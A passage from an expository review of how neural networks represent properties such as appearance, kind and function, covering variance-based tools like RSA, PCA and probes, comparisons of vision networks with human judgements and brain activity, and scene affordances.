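Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the activations each property accounts for. If φ(x) is the list of activations for input x, with the average subtracted, and f(x) is the value of the property, they fitted the linear map W that best predicts φ(x) from f(x). The property's share of the variance is

R² = 1 − E‖W f(x) − φ(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖²,

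where E is the average over inputs. In the last layer before the output, the easy property's share was over 50 per cent and the hard property's about 5 per cent, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, a follow-up that works out the consequences for neuroscience. The easy property's share went on growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew most while the network was learning the hard one.

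One cause of the gap is the order of learning. Networks learn easy properties first, and training on the hard one first narrowed the gap. Another cause is that a network can compute a hard property in several ways, each with different intermediate results. To check whether exactly one of two digits is 1, it can compute "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A measure of only the final answer misses these intermediate results. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues both counted every pattern of the relevant digits and trained the hard property first, but counting the patterns alone did not remove it.

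Several other details of training changed the shares without changing what the network could do. A property present in 10 per cent of the examples got a smaller share than an equally difficult one present in half of them. In transformers that output several properties in sequence, the earlier ones generally got larger shares. The number of possible answers for a property also seemed to affect its share. In a transformer that answered questions about English sentences, a noun's identity accounted for far more of the variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural.

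The bias doesn't always favour simple or surface properties. In one set of transformers that classified strings of nested brackets, the type of the first bracket accounted for the largest share of variance near the output, but nesting depth accounted for the largest share at the end of the encoder, the part that reads the input. In ResNets trained to report colour, texture and shape together, shape accounted for most variance, even though the networks learned colour first. On images with three objects and only two possible answers per question, they favoured colour and texture again. Some small networks slightly favoured the hard property when trained with both Adam, a common optimiser, and dropout, which switches off random units.

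Under Braun and colleagues' formulas, a last layer that minimises its activations and output weights would give equal shares to two independent yes-or-no outputs of the same size. The ten-to-one ratio between these shares suggests that ordinary training stops well short of that minimum. Weight decay, the penalty that favoured the more compact code in the earlier example, did not generally remove the bias.

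### What unequal shares do to distances

Suppose the last layer has two units. The first is 3 or −3 depending on the easy property, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The output uses both units, so the network gets both answers right. The table compares this network's distances with those of two networks that each have only one of these units.

| Two inputs that differ in | Network with both | Easy property only | Hard property only |
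|---|---|---|---|
| the hard property | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| the easy property | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| both | 6.3 | 6 | 2 |

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the network that computes both properties has a correlation of 0.998 with the network that computes only the easy property and −0.44 with the one that computes only the hard property. A network that didn't compute the hard property at all would score −0.5 on the second comparison, so RSA barely registers that this network computes it.

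Lampinen and colleagues found that two trained networks computing hard properties could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. In Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments, two networks trained to name textures had an RSA correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.62 for two trained to name shapes. Two untrained networks also scored 0.62, though they could do neither task.

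Other tools that depend on variance have the same weakness. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and researchers often plot only the first two. When Lampinen and colleagues kept just those two, one of their networks still got the easy property right every time, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. In the two-unit example, leaving out the first unit adds 9 to the squared error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and leaving out the second adds 1, so an SAE with limited capacity would drop the second. Lampinen and colleagues expect SAEs to miss important features for this reason, but did not test this prediction.

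A property that accounts for little of the variance in a network's activations can still have a large effect on its answers. Lampinen and colleagues steered one of their networks by pushing its activations along the difference between their average with a property and their average without it. This flipped the network's answers about that property and didn't change its answers about the other property unless the push was extremely large. The hard property needed the smaller push, as expected from the example, where the second unit's two values are only 2 apart and the first unit's are 6 apart.

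Changing the measure of distance does not solve the problem. Cosine distance, which compares directions and ignores length, gave similar results. Scaling every direction to the same variance would amplify noise, because a network with two outputs needs at most two directions in its last layer. Interventions are better evidence, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same variance-based tools, and so may confirm one mechanism without ever finding another. In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of what the system can do and looking for whatever supports each ability. They also point out an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted. Every step is orderly, but no simple probe would find the quantities involved. This encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which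 may be one reason to expect more readable codes in brains and networks.

If a network's activations for a red mug are closer to those for a red colander than to those for a white mug, colour accounts for more of the variance than function does. The network may still represent what mugs are for, and use that information, along directions that contribute little to the distance.

### The same pictures with different targets

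The distances between pictures inside a network do change when the required output changes. In *Categories vs Semantic Features*, Suresh, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained two AlexNets on the same 330,000 photographs from 86 categories. One had to name the category, and the other had to produce its semantic features, which are properties that people associate with the category, taken from lists collected by a research group in Leuven. The two networks ended up with very different distances between pictures throughout their layers.

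Since the lists describe kinds of things and not single photographs, both networks had the same 86 groups to tell apart. What differed was how the correct answers for those groups were related. An invented list of four properties illustrates this:

| | People drink from it | Has a handle | Is alive | Gives milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Glass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

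The correct outputs for mug and glass differ in one of the four properties, and those for mug and cow differ in all four. Category labels are all equally different from one another, so only training a network to output the properties pushes it to place mugs nearer to glasses than to cows.

Suresh and colleagues also asked people to compare objects in groups of three, and the network trained on properties predicted their judgements better than the other network did. People supplied both the properties and the judgements, so some agreement was likely. The result also doesn't show that use in particular made the difference, because lists of this kind mix what a thing is for with its parts, its looks and its kind. Testing use separately would require a third network trained only on properties about use, such as "people drink from it", and a fourth trained only on visible properties.

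### Reward as the answer

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2015) trained a network to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. For each possible move, the network estimated the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. Here, two screens belong to the same task category if each move is worth as much in one as in the other.

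Mnih and colleagues recorded their network's last hidden layer during two hours of *Space Invaders* and plotted it with t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. Screens that looked alike tended to land together, but so did some screens that looked different and for which the network predicted similar rewards. For example, screens near the end of a level landed close together whether or not the player's shields were still standing. Mnih and colleagues' explanation was that the shields matter little at that stage. They picked these examples from a map of one game and did not vary appearance and reward independently. The map is evidence that grouping by reward occurs, but we can't tell from it how much of the overall distance between screens reward accounts for.

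Expected reward is also a crude measure of what a situation is good for. A ball about to pass the player on the left can be worth as much as one about to pass on the right, yet the two call for opposite moves. *Bisimulation* is a stricter standard, which researchers borrowed from the theory of computation. Two states are equivalent if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to equivalent states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) turned this into a distance. In one common form,

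d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ],

where r is the immediate reward, P gives the probabilities of the next states, and γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. W is the cost of turning one set of probabilities into the other when moving probability from one state to another costs the distance between them. If every action has a certain outcome, W is simply the distance between the two next states.

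If two states are the same except that one leads to 10 extra points two steps later whatever the player does, then with γ = 0.9 they are 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 apart. Two states that differ only in a background that never affects reward are 0 apart, however different they look. The definition compares the results of each action, so it is closer to grouping by affordance than a class label is.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an encoder so that distances between its codes matched estimates of this bisimulation distance. They tested it on simulated robots with unrelated videos playing in the background. The encoder coped with these distractions better than methods that learn by rebuilding the image, which have to represent the videos too. The result shows that networks can learn to group by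 consequences when the objective requires it, but it is no evidence that they do so without such an objective. The objective also doesn't train the encoder to keep information that doesn't affect the current task's reward, even if a later task needs it. If the reward is almost always zero, nearly all the target distances are zero too.

### Separate parts for separate tasks

A network that learns several tasks may also divide its parts among them, so that different parts play different causal roles. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) investigated why the human brain has areas specialised for faces. They trained networks of the same design on either faces or objects. According to *A tale of two lexica*, the face-trained networks were worse than the object-trained ones at recognising objects, and the object-trained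 networks were worse at recognising faces. They then trained a network on both tasks without building in any division between them. Disabling the filters that mattered most for recognising faces harmed face recognition far more than object recognition, and disabling those that mattered most for objects had the reverse effect.

Faces differ from other objects in appearance, kind and task, so the division could be based on any of the three. The two tasks also make different demands, because telling faces apart depends on small differences within a single kind of thing. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, later trained networks on different combinations of face and object tasks and tested them on objects that happen to look like faces, for which appearance and kind conflict. How the networks represented these objects depended on whether they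 had been trained to sort objects into categories.

Checking whether units respond to faces is a weaker test of their function than disabling them. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, found units that responded selectively to faces in an AlexNet whose weights they had randomly shuffled. No training had shaped these units, so they had not been selected for any function.

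Recurrent networks allow a cleaner comparison because many tasks can use the same simple stimuli. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained them on 20 tasks from psychology laboratories, such as pointing away from a stimulus or choosing the stronger of two, and measured how much each unit's activity varied during each task. In some networks, the units formed groups that served particular tasks, but in networks whose units used tanh, a function that levels off smoothly at both ends, most units took part in many tasks and no clear groups appeared. Driscoll and colleagues (2024) later found that recurrent networks reuse patterns of activity across tasks that need the same computation, such as remembering a direction, and suggested that this structure need not correspond to single units.

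A two-unit example shows how that could happen. Suppose the first unit carries *p* + *q* and the second carries *p* − *q*, where *p* is the signal for one task and *q* is the signal for another. Removing either unit damages both tasks. But the sum of the two units depends only on *p* and their difference only on *q*, so removing one of those combinations damages only one task.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this idea on networks of 256 units that had learned 11 of these tasks. They looked for two separate blocks, each sufficient for one task, first by sorting the units themselves, then by allowing any rotation of the activations, and finally by allowing a more general reversible linear map. To test the blocks, they set one to zero throughout a trial and measured accuracy on both tasks. Their index is the smaller of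 the two accuracy losses on the blocks' own tasks minus the larger of the two losses on the other tasks, or zero if that is negative. For example, if disabling the blocks lowered accuracy by 60 and 50 points on their own tasks and by 10 and 15 points on the other tasks, the index would be 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35.

They report results for two tasks that share no computation, pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two:

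| Type of network | Single units | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus units (no upper limit) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh units | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The other two columns show that the tanh network has separate parts for the two tasks, though the separation is weaker than in the softplus network. The single-unit measure doesn't detect these parts, and searching for the best assignment of units raised its index only to 0.08. But the researchers had to know the two tasks in advance and train the map to separate them. A flexible enough map might also create a division that the network doesn't use, although Saha and colleagues report control experiments as evidence against this. The two tasks also have nothing in common, which is the easiest case for finding separate parts.

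Saha and colleagues extended the search to existing image networks, using pictures of 100 scenes, each in 100 artistic styles. In one transformer, sorting the units into a "style" block and a "content" block barely separated the two. When they used a general linear map instead, a picture's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content block did. Content here includes shape and layout, so the division is largely between two kinds of appearance. For images, they measured only which pictures were neighbours and did not test what the network could do with either block disabled.

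In language models, Saha and colleagues separated sentences with the same meaning from sentences with the same grammatical pattern. They acknowledge that paraphrases often share many words, so the "meaning" block may partly reflect shared vocabulary. The grammar result is harder to explain that way, because sentences with the same pattern had almost no words in common at the same positions.

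## Vision networks compared with human judgement and brain activity

Most research comparing human and artificial vision uses networks already trained for a practical job, such as naming the object in a photograph. Researchers therefore have to separate appearance from kind or use in the test pictures. The experiment with cow mugs was one attempt to do this.

### Cow mugs in networks and in the brain

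Bracci and colleagues tested two networks, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, trained to sort about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. About 40 per cent of the classes are animals and 60 per cent are objects, but the labels did not mark that division. The researchers measured how far apart their 27 pictures were in the last layer, which has one unit for each class. They also asked volunteers to arrange the pictures on a screen by similarity, without telling them what to count as similar.

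They then correlated these distances with two tables of predictions, an appearance table that placed the lookalikes near the animals and an animacy table that placed them near the ordinary objects.

| | Correlation with appearance | Correlation with animacy |
|---|---|---|
| People's arrangements | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| VGG-19 | −0.04 | 0.73 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.01 | 0.55 |

The animacy and appearance tables correlate at 0.07 with each other, so a system that followed animacy perfectly would still score 0.07 for appearance. The networks scored about zero for appearance, so they showed no overall tendency to place lookalikes near animals. People's arrangements reflected both properties. A system that placed the lookalikes exactly halfway between the animals and the ordinary objects, with no differences inside each group, would score 0.73 on both tables.

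Although the networks grouped the lookalikes with objects, they still placed a lookalike, on average, closer to the animal it resembled than to other animals. The duck-shaped kettle, for example, was closer to the duck than its grouping with objects would suggest.

Bracci and colleagues measured brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue. The 16 people whose scans they analysed saw every picture 48 times. In half the runs, participants judged whether the picture showed a living animal, and in the other half, whether it looked like an animal. For a cow-shaped mug, the right answer is "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second.

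The researchers focused on the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects. Activity there matched the appearance table better than the animacy table, and changing the task made no measurable difference. The area grouped cow mugs with animals even while people had to report that a cow mug is not alive. Its front part distinguished lookalikes from real animals slightly. It also related the duck-shaped kettle to the duck, but not reliably to the ordinary kettle.

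Bracci and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured a system that detects animals too readily, since mistaking a bush for a lion is less dangerous than the opposite error. If so, the system's selected function is to detect animals, and its response to a cow-shaped mug is a side effect. Their experiment did not test this.

It is also unclear what the networks' grouping depended on. Each unit in the last layer corresponds to a training class, so an object's class should matter there. But animacy also fitted the grouping better than appearance in every earlier layer, including those that respond mostly to simple patterns such as edges. Simple resemblance probably contributed. Measured pixel by pixel, a lookalike was closer to its matching object than to other objects, but not reliably closer to its matching animal than to other animals. However, activity in the first visual area of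 the cortex, which also responds to simple patterns, matched neither table, so simple resemblance may not explain the division between whole groups.

In this experiment, "appearance" also meant only likeness to an animal, with its eyes, limbs and body. A cow mug has those features, but it also has the glazed surface of a mug, so a network that relied on texture could place it with other mugs while still grouping objects by how they look.

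### Training that makes a cow mug resemble a cow

Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, looked for training that would make networks treat animal-shaped objects as the visual cortex does, a tendency they call the animal bias. They succeeded when they explicitly included such objects in the training.

None of the alternatives they considered produced the bias:

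- training on the broad distinction between animate and inanimate things
- sensitivity to faces and bodies
- a preference for shape over texture
- categories chosen to match those that matter in people's everyday surroundings
- recurrent connections, which feed a network's activity back into itself
- visual processing informed by language.

A network that paid more attention to shape did not bring cow mugs and cows closer together, which counts against the idea that networks separate them only because of the mugs' glazed texture. Training on animate and inanimate things did not bring them closer either, but that is less surprising because a cow mug is inanimate.

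Duyck and colleagues conclude that people's learning history can explain the bias. This is plausible, since adults often point to a plastic cow and tell a child it is a cow. However, the experiment shows only that experience with lookalikes is enough to produce the bias in a network. People could have acquired it another way, such as through evolution, as Bracci and colleagues suggested. For networks, the experiment shows that the grouping can change with the training examples, so a standard network's treatment of cow mugs is not a fixed property of artificial vision.

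### Finding the odd one out

The lookalike experiment tested two hypotheses set in advance. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) instead started from many choices and worked out which properties could explain them.

The task is to look at three pictures and pick the one least like the other two. How alike two pictures seem depends on the third. A red mug and a white glass go together if the third picture is a cow, but the choice is harder if it is a red colander. Mahner and colleagues used 4.7 million human choices about pictures of 1,854 objects. To get equivalent choices from the network VGG-16, they used 13 pictures of each object and took the activations in the layer before the output. For each of 20 million random sets of three pictures, they calculated the dot product of each pair's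 activations, treated the pair with the largest dot product as most alike, and counted the remaining picture as the odd one out.

They then fitted a model to each set of choices. The model describes every object *i* by a short list of numbers **y**ᵢ, each of which says how strongly the object has some property. The probability that *i* and *j* go together, with *k* left out, is

P(i, j) = exp(**y**ᵢ·**y**ⱼ) / [exp(**y**ᵢ·**y**ⱼ) + exp(**y**ᵢ·**y**ₖ) + exp(**y**ⱼ·**y**ₖ)].

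The numbers could not be negative, and the fitting procedure kept most of them at zero so that a few dimensions would describe each object. The dimensions were not specified in advance. The procedure produced 68 for people and 70 for the network.

To illustrate how the model works, suppose it has just two dimensions, "for drinking" and "red". In a person's choices, drinking vessels have strength 2 on the first dimension and red things have strength 1 on the second. In a network's choices, drinking vessels have strength 1 and red things have strength 2.

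| Three objects | Person's odd one out | Network's odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| Red mug, white glass, red colander | Colander (94%) | Glass (94%) |
| Red mug, red glass, white colander | Colander (99%) | Colander (99%) |

In the bottom row, the person and the network make the same choice with the same confidence, so comparing only their choices would not reveal how they differ. Four fifths of the score that joins the mug and glass comes from drinking for the person and from redness for the network.

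To find out what the dimensions meant, Mahner and colleagues showed 12 people grids of pictures for each network dimension, ranging from the strongest examples to weaker ones, and asked them to give each dimension up to five labels. They took labels for the human dimensions from an earlier study. Two experts then rated every dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic (about meaning), mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They agreed 82 per cent of the time, and a third rater settled the disagreements.

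The experts found five of the 68 human dimensions and six of the network's 70 unclear. They classed the others as visual, such as "round", "green" and "stringy", semantic, such as "food-related" and "technology-related", or mixed. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, with only a few mixed ones, while the network had a much larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. The bias was weaker in CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions.

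Mahner and colleagues also tested which dimensions mattered most to each choice by removing one at a time from the model and checking how much the predicted choice changed. For people, the most important dimension was usually semantic, while for the network it was more often visual or mixed. In many cases, as in the bottom row of the invented example, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions.

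Some of the network's dimensions seemed to match human ones but differed from them on particular pictures. The network's closest counterpart to the human "animal" dimension was weak for some animals and strong for cages, mesh and natural objects. It would have looked like an animal dimension to anyone who saw only the pictures that scored highest on it.

The evidence for the visual bias depends heavily on the expert ratings. As a check, Mahner and colleagues predicted each dimension from word representations learned from text alone, assuming that text would predict semantic dimensions better than visual ones. The results generally matched the experts' judgements of which dimensions were semantic. But in the supplement, they also report that people and networks had a very similar semantic bias on this measure, so the evidence for a difference between them is weaker than the main text suggests.

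"Semantic" is also much broader than "functional". Food is a use category, but "technology-related" mixes kind and use, and the semantic dimensions included softness. The study shows that people rely more than the network does on knowledge beyond looks, but not how much of that knowledge concerns use.

These results are compatible with those for cow mugs, where the networks ignored the animal shape, because the two experiments measured different things. Bracci and colleagues compared animals with objects in a small set of pictures, and a network can separate those groups well by appearance if it relies on features other than eyes and limbs. Mahner and colleagues examined all the properties that influenced choices among 1,854 objects. They also used the layer before the output, while Bracci and colleagues got their main result from the output layer. A network can therefore group a cow mug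 with other objects and still organise most objects by colour, shape and texture.

### What a scene allows people to do

Researchers who study scenes have come closer to measuring use separately from kind, by asking people what they could do in a place.

Groen and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, described scenes in three ways: the actions people said they could carry out there, the objects people named, and the activations in a late layer of an AlexNet trained on object labels. Because these descriptions often agree, the researchers searched more than 10,000 random sets of 30 scene categories for one in which they agreed as little as possible. In the chosen set, the distances between categories under the three descriptions had correlations of only 0.23 to 0.26.

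Twenty people looked at the scenes in a scanner while doing an unrelated task. On another day they arranged 120 photographs by similarity, "whatever that means to you". To find the share of the results that only the action labels could explain, Groen and colleagues compared two regressions:

unique share of actions = R²(actions, objects and network) − R²(objects and network).

The three descriptions together explained 50.3 per cent of the variance in people's average arrangement. The table gives each description's unique share as a percentage of the variance the three explained together. The place areas are parts of the visual cortex that respond more strongly to scenes than to faces or single objects.

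| | Actions | Network | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's arrangements | 37.6 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Parahippocampal place area | 0.3 | 71.1 | 5.3 |
| Occipital place area | 2.6 | 68.9 | 2.3 |

Removing the action labels would reduce the explained variance in people's arrangements from 50.3 to about 31.4 per cent. People therefore grouped scenes partly by what one can do in them, which neither the network nor the list of objects fully captured. Activity in the two brain areas matched the network much more closely than it matched the actions.

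The action labels and the arrangements both came from people, so they might agree partly because both draw on human knowledge that isn't specifically about actions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the object labels also came from people and explained almost nothing on their own.

The scanner task might also have discouraged people from thinking about what they saw, so Groen and colleagues scanned eight people while they silently named each scene. This strengthened the two areas' match with the network but not their match with the actions. The researchers found activity that partly followed the action labels outside the areas that specialise in scenes. But three of the four categories that stood out most there showed people doing things, so these regions may have responded to bodies or movement rather than to the actions that a place allows. *Behaviorally-relevant features of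 observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* suggests that relying on still pictures may have led researchers to underestimate how much the brain represents the meaning of actions.

### Where one can walk

Bonner and Epstein (2018), in *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, studied a narrower kind of affordance and got a different result. They showed people 50 photographs of indoor spaces and asked them to draw, with a mouse, the paths they would take from the bottom of each picture. They then counted how many paths led in each direction in each picture. They treated two rooms as alike if people's paths through them went in similar directions, even if one was a kitchen and the other an office.

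Activity in the occipital place area reflected the directions in which a person could walk through a scene, even though the people in the scanner only had to press a button when they saw a bathroom. Bonner and Epstein then tested a network trained to name types of scene. The match between its layers and walking directions grew over the first layers, peaked in the fifth of eight, and fell in the last three, which are closest to the scene labels. The fifth layer also accounted for more than half of what walking directions explained in the occipital place area.

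The researchers altered the pictures and recalculated the distances to find out which parts mattered. Removing colour made little difference, and pictures reduced to fine detail or to horizontal and vertical edges preserved more than half of the network's explanatory power. Blurred pictures preserved much less. In one test, a narrow strip near the bottom of the picture accounted for about 70 per cent of the network's explanatory power in the occipital place area, which is consistent with the floor mattering most.

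Bonner and Epstein also picked out the 50 units in the fifth layer that best matched walking directions and brain activity. Most responded to doorways, to large stretches of floor or wall, or to places where surfaces meet, such as the edge between wall and floor. The distances between pictures in these units correlated at 0.35 with those in the occipital place area. This is above 0.30, the highest correlation Bonner and Epstein estimated any model could reach given the noise in the scans, probably because they had selected the units by their match with the same scans.

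Testing the same 50 units on new pictures avoids this problem. They distinguished natural landscapes that people judged easy to move through from difficult ones better than about 99 per cent of random sets of 50 units from that layer, so they had not merely matched peculiarities of the indoor photographs.

It is less clear whether this counts as grouping by function. In a furnished room, where people can walk depends largely on the visible layout of floor, walls and doors, so a network that represents layout will match the walking directions even if nothing in it relates specifically to walking. The result shows that a network can pick up an affordance from appearance, but not that it groups scenes by that affordance when the layout suggests something else. A glass door, for example, would be a harder test because people can open it and walk through what looks like an uninterrupted surface.

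### Walking, swimming and climbing

Bartnik and Groen (2023) suggest that the two scene studies had conflicting results partly because they used different ranges of scenes and actions, and defined affordances differently. Playing a sport and turning left through a door are both things people can do in a place, but they may not depend on the same visual information.

Bartnik and colleagues (2025), in *Representation of locomotive action affordances*, asked people which of six ways of moving, including walking, swimming and climbing, were possible in pictures of indoor and outdoor places. The judgements formed distinct groups that varied along at least three dimensions, so a single scale from easy to difficult could not describe them. Activity in the parts of the visual cortex that respond to scenes reflected which actions were possible, independently of objects, surface materials, scene category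 and the task people did in the scanner.

This revises Groen and colleagues' account of the brain. Scene areas can represent what people can do in a place, at least when the actions are ways of moving. The earlier negative result still holds for the broader set of actions and the 30 scene categories in that experiment.

Networks trained on objects, scenes and several other visual tasks matched these affordances less well than they matched the objects in the pictures. Bartnik and colleagues then trained networks on affordance labels and, in another test, used representations of language that focused on affordances. Both approaches brought the networks closer to human judgement, but some difference remained. *Distinct representation of navigational action affordances*, an earlier version of the study, reports that a model combining images with language came closest.

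### Do the training labels explain the results?

One possible reading of all these studies is that networks learn the distinctions in their training labels but not uses that the labels leave out. ImageNet labels separate mugs from animals, so the networks group a cow mug with the objects. The labels do not mark what people can do in a place, so AlexNet did not capture part of what made scenes seem alike to people. Training with lookalikes changed how networks represented cow mugs, and training on affordance labels improved the match with people's judgements of affordances. This reading also fits the earlier finding by Suresh and colleagues that networks trained on category names arranged the same photographs differently from networks trained on properties.

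The walking paths fit this account less easily, because the scene-type labels didn't include where people could walk. The network still represented this information, most clearly in the fifth layer and more weakly in the layers closest to the labels. The layout of a room helps to distinguish a corridor from a kitchen, so a network can represent layout as a step towards naming the scene. This supports a more limited version of the account, in which a network can retain signs of a use that its labels leave out if those signs help it predict the labels, though they may fade near the output.

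The visual bias that Mahner and colleagues found is a more serious difficulty, because labels such as "mug" and "dog" name kinds, and one might expect dimensions about kind to dominate just before the output. The bias may arise because telling 1,000 classes apart requires a great deal of visual detail. Training on category labels also doesn't directly reward a network for representing what mugs and glasses have in common. But Barlow Twins, which also has a visual bias, learns from images without labels, so labels can't be the only cause. The images themselves or the way the networks learn must also contribute.

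The account also does not explain why a gap remained after training on affordance labels. The networks may have needed more examples, or still pictures may lack information that people acquire by moving around. People also know what their own bodies can do, which affects whether they judge a slope climbable. The experiment by Bartnik and colleagues shows that the choice of labels matters, but it does not rule out these explanations.

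The account explains which distinctions training strengthens better than it explains which ones networks miss, because a network can contain information about a distinction that training did not strengthen. Researchers could test the account more strictly by training two otherwise identical networks on pictures in which an object's use and kind vary independently, labelling the pictures by use for one network and by kind for the other.

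### Confounded pictures

All the comparisons of distances above use representational similarity analysis (RSA) or a close relative, so they can distinguish grouping by appearance from grouping by function only if the two differ enough across the pictures used. If the table of distances in appearance had a correlation of 0.9 with the table of distances in function, a network whose distances matched appearance exactly would still score 0.9 for function.

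In natural scenes, the type of scene, its layout and its pattern of edges are hard to separate because they vary together. Forests, for example, have many vertical edges and enclosed spaces, while beaches are open and have a clear horizon. Groen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which three such properties all explained the same part of the brain's responses.

Object pictures have a similar problem, because objects of the same kind often have similar uses. *Learning Intermediate Features of Object Affordances* (2020) describes an analysis in which researchers assigned possible actions to the ImageNet classes and plotted the classes by those actions. Most living things lay along one axis, most small household items along another, and vehicles and machines along a third. A network that grouped these pictures only by kind could therefore appear to group them by use.

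Dividing the explained variance into unique and shared parts helps, but it doesn't show which property accounts for the shared part. If two descriptions explain the same 30 per cent, either could be responsible, or something else correlated with both. If an object's use has only a small unique share, that is therefore weak evidence that use doesn't matter.

Choosing pictures in which the properties disagree reduces this problem but also changes the results. In an earlier study by Greene and colleagues, with 311 scene categories, network features uniquely accounted for 7.1 per cent of the explained variance in human judgements. When Groen and colleagues reanalysed those judgements for only the 30 categories they had selected, the network's unique share rose to 28.0 per cent, while that of the action labels changed much less, from 45.2 to 42.8 per cent. The people, their judgements and the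 network's training were the same, so the fourfold rise came from the selection of categories, and percentages like these describe a particular set of pictures rather than human vision in general.

### The choice of distance and other limits

Researchers also have to choose how to measure distance. Suppose three units have activations of (1, 2, 3) for picture A, (2, 4, 6) for picture B and (1, 3, 2) for picture C.

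| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the correlation | 0 | 0.5 |
| Straight-line distance | 3.7 | 1.4 |

A and B are identical by correlation because their patterns rise in the same proportions, but A is much closer to C by straight-line distance. Neither measure is wrong. They disagree because correlation ignores the overall strength of the response, which straight-line distance includes. A photo of a mug in dim light might produce the same pattern of activations as one in bright light, but at half the strength, so the choice of measure could determine whether the researcher treats the two pictures as similar.

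Bracci and colleagues checked their result by training classifiers to recognise the three groups from brain activity. The results confirmed that the visual cortex responds to lookalikes more as it does to animals than to objects. When the researchers tested the classifiers on triads left out of training, the classifiers still confused lookalikes with animals more often than with objects, but the difference was statistically reliable only in the back part of the area. The check makes the main conclusion less dependent on one arbitrary choice of measure, but it can't correct for the oddness of the lookalikes themselves.

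The way researchers fit a network to brain data can matter as much as the distance measure they choose. Plain RSA counts every unit equally, but researchers can instead give some features more weight so that the network matches the brain as well as possible. Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*, compared nine networks with between 8 and 201 layers in this way. All nine predicted activity well in inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects. The relevant information is therefore available in each network, but the distances before the weighting may still have been quite different from those in the brain.

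Scores also have to be judged against the highest score that noise in the data allows. If noise in the scans limits any possible model to a correlation of 0.30, then 0.28 is nearly perfect. Even with a correlation of 0.55, which Mahner and colleagues found between people and VGG-16, there can be large differences in what the similarities depend on. A low score can also mislead, because two networks can do the same task with very different internal representations.

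Human judgement can also depend on the task. Bracci and colleagues let people take their time arranging the pictures, and note that a task based on reaction times might have matched the visual cortex better. Someone who glances at a cow mug may briefly see a cow, but put it with the mugs when arranging pictures on a screen. Instructions don't always make a difference, however. Mahner and colleagues told one group to focus on the object and another to consider the whole picture, and people's choices of the odd one out were about as consistent between the groups as within them.

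Bonner and Epstein changed the pictures and found out which visual details supported the match between the network's activity and the paths people would take. They did not disable the units that responded to floors and doorways to see whether the network could still name the room. Without such a test, it remains unknown whether those units help it do so, however closely their activity follows those paths.

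## Probes of language models

A researcher can separate appearance from function in text by rewriting a passage in different words that serve the same purpose. Most of the evidence about how language models group such passages comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. A probe uses only the directions that help it predict the property, so it can detect a property that contributes little to the distance between two texts' activations. Probes are therefore more sensitive than comparisons of distance, but their results are easier to misread.

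### Training and testing a probe

A researcher can test whether a language model distinguishes physics problems about energy from problems about forces by fitting a probe to the model's activations, so that its output is positive for energy and negative for force. The activations may be averaged over all the tokens or come from a single token, often the last one because its activations can include information from all the earlier tokens. The researcher scores the probe on problems set aside for testing, then repeats the procedure for other layers.

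The simplest score is accuracy. Many studies instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen energy problem a higher value than a randomly chosen force problem. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

A high score on new problems shows that the probe has not just memorised the old ones. But it may still have learned something that merely correlates with the label, just as the probe for drinking vessels detects only their shape.

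### A probe that reads the wrong property

In this invented example, a layer has two units. The first outputs 3 for a problem about a spring and −3 for one about a pulley. The second outputs 1 if conservation of energy solves the problem and −1 if Newton's second law does. The training set contains only spring problems solved by conservation of energy and pulley problems solved by Newton's second law.

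One simple way to fit a probe is to subtract the average activations for one label from those for the other. This gives (6, 2), which points in the same direction as (3, 1), so the probe multiplies the first unit's activation by 3 and adds the second's.

| Problem | Activations | Probe's value | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, energy | (3, 1) | 10 | Energy (right) |
| Pulley, force | (−3, −1) | −10 | Force (right) |
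| Spring, force | (3, −1) | 8 | Energy (wrong) |
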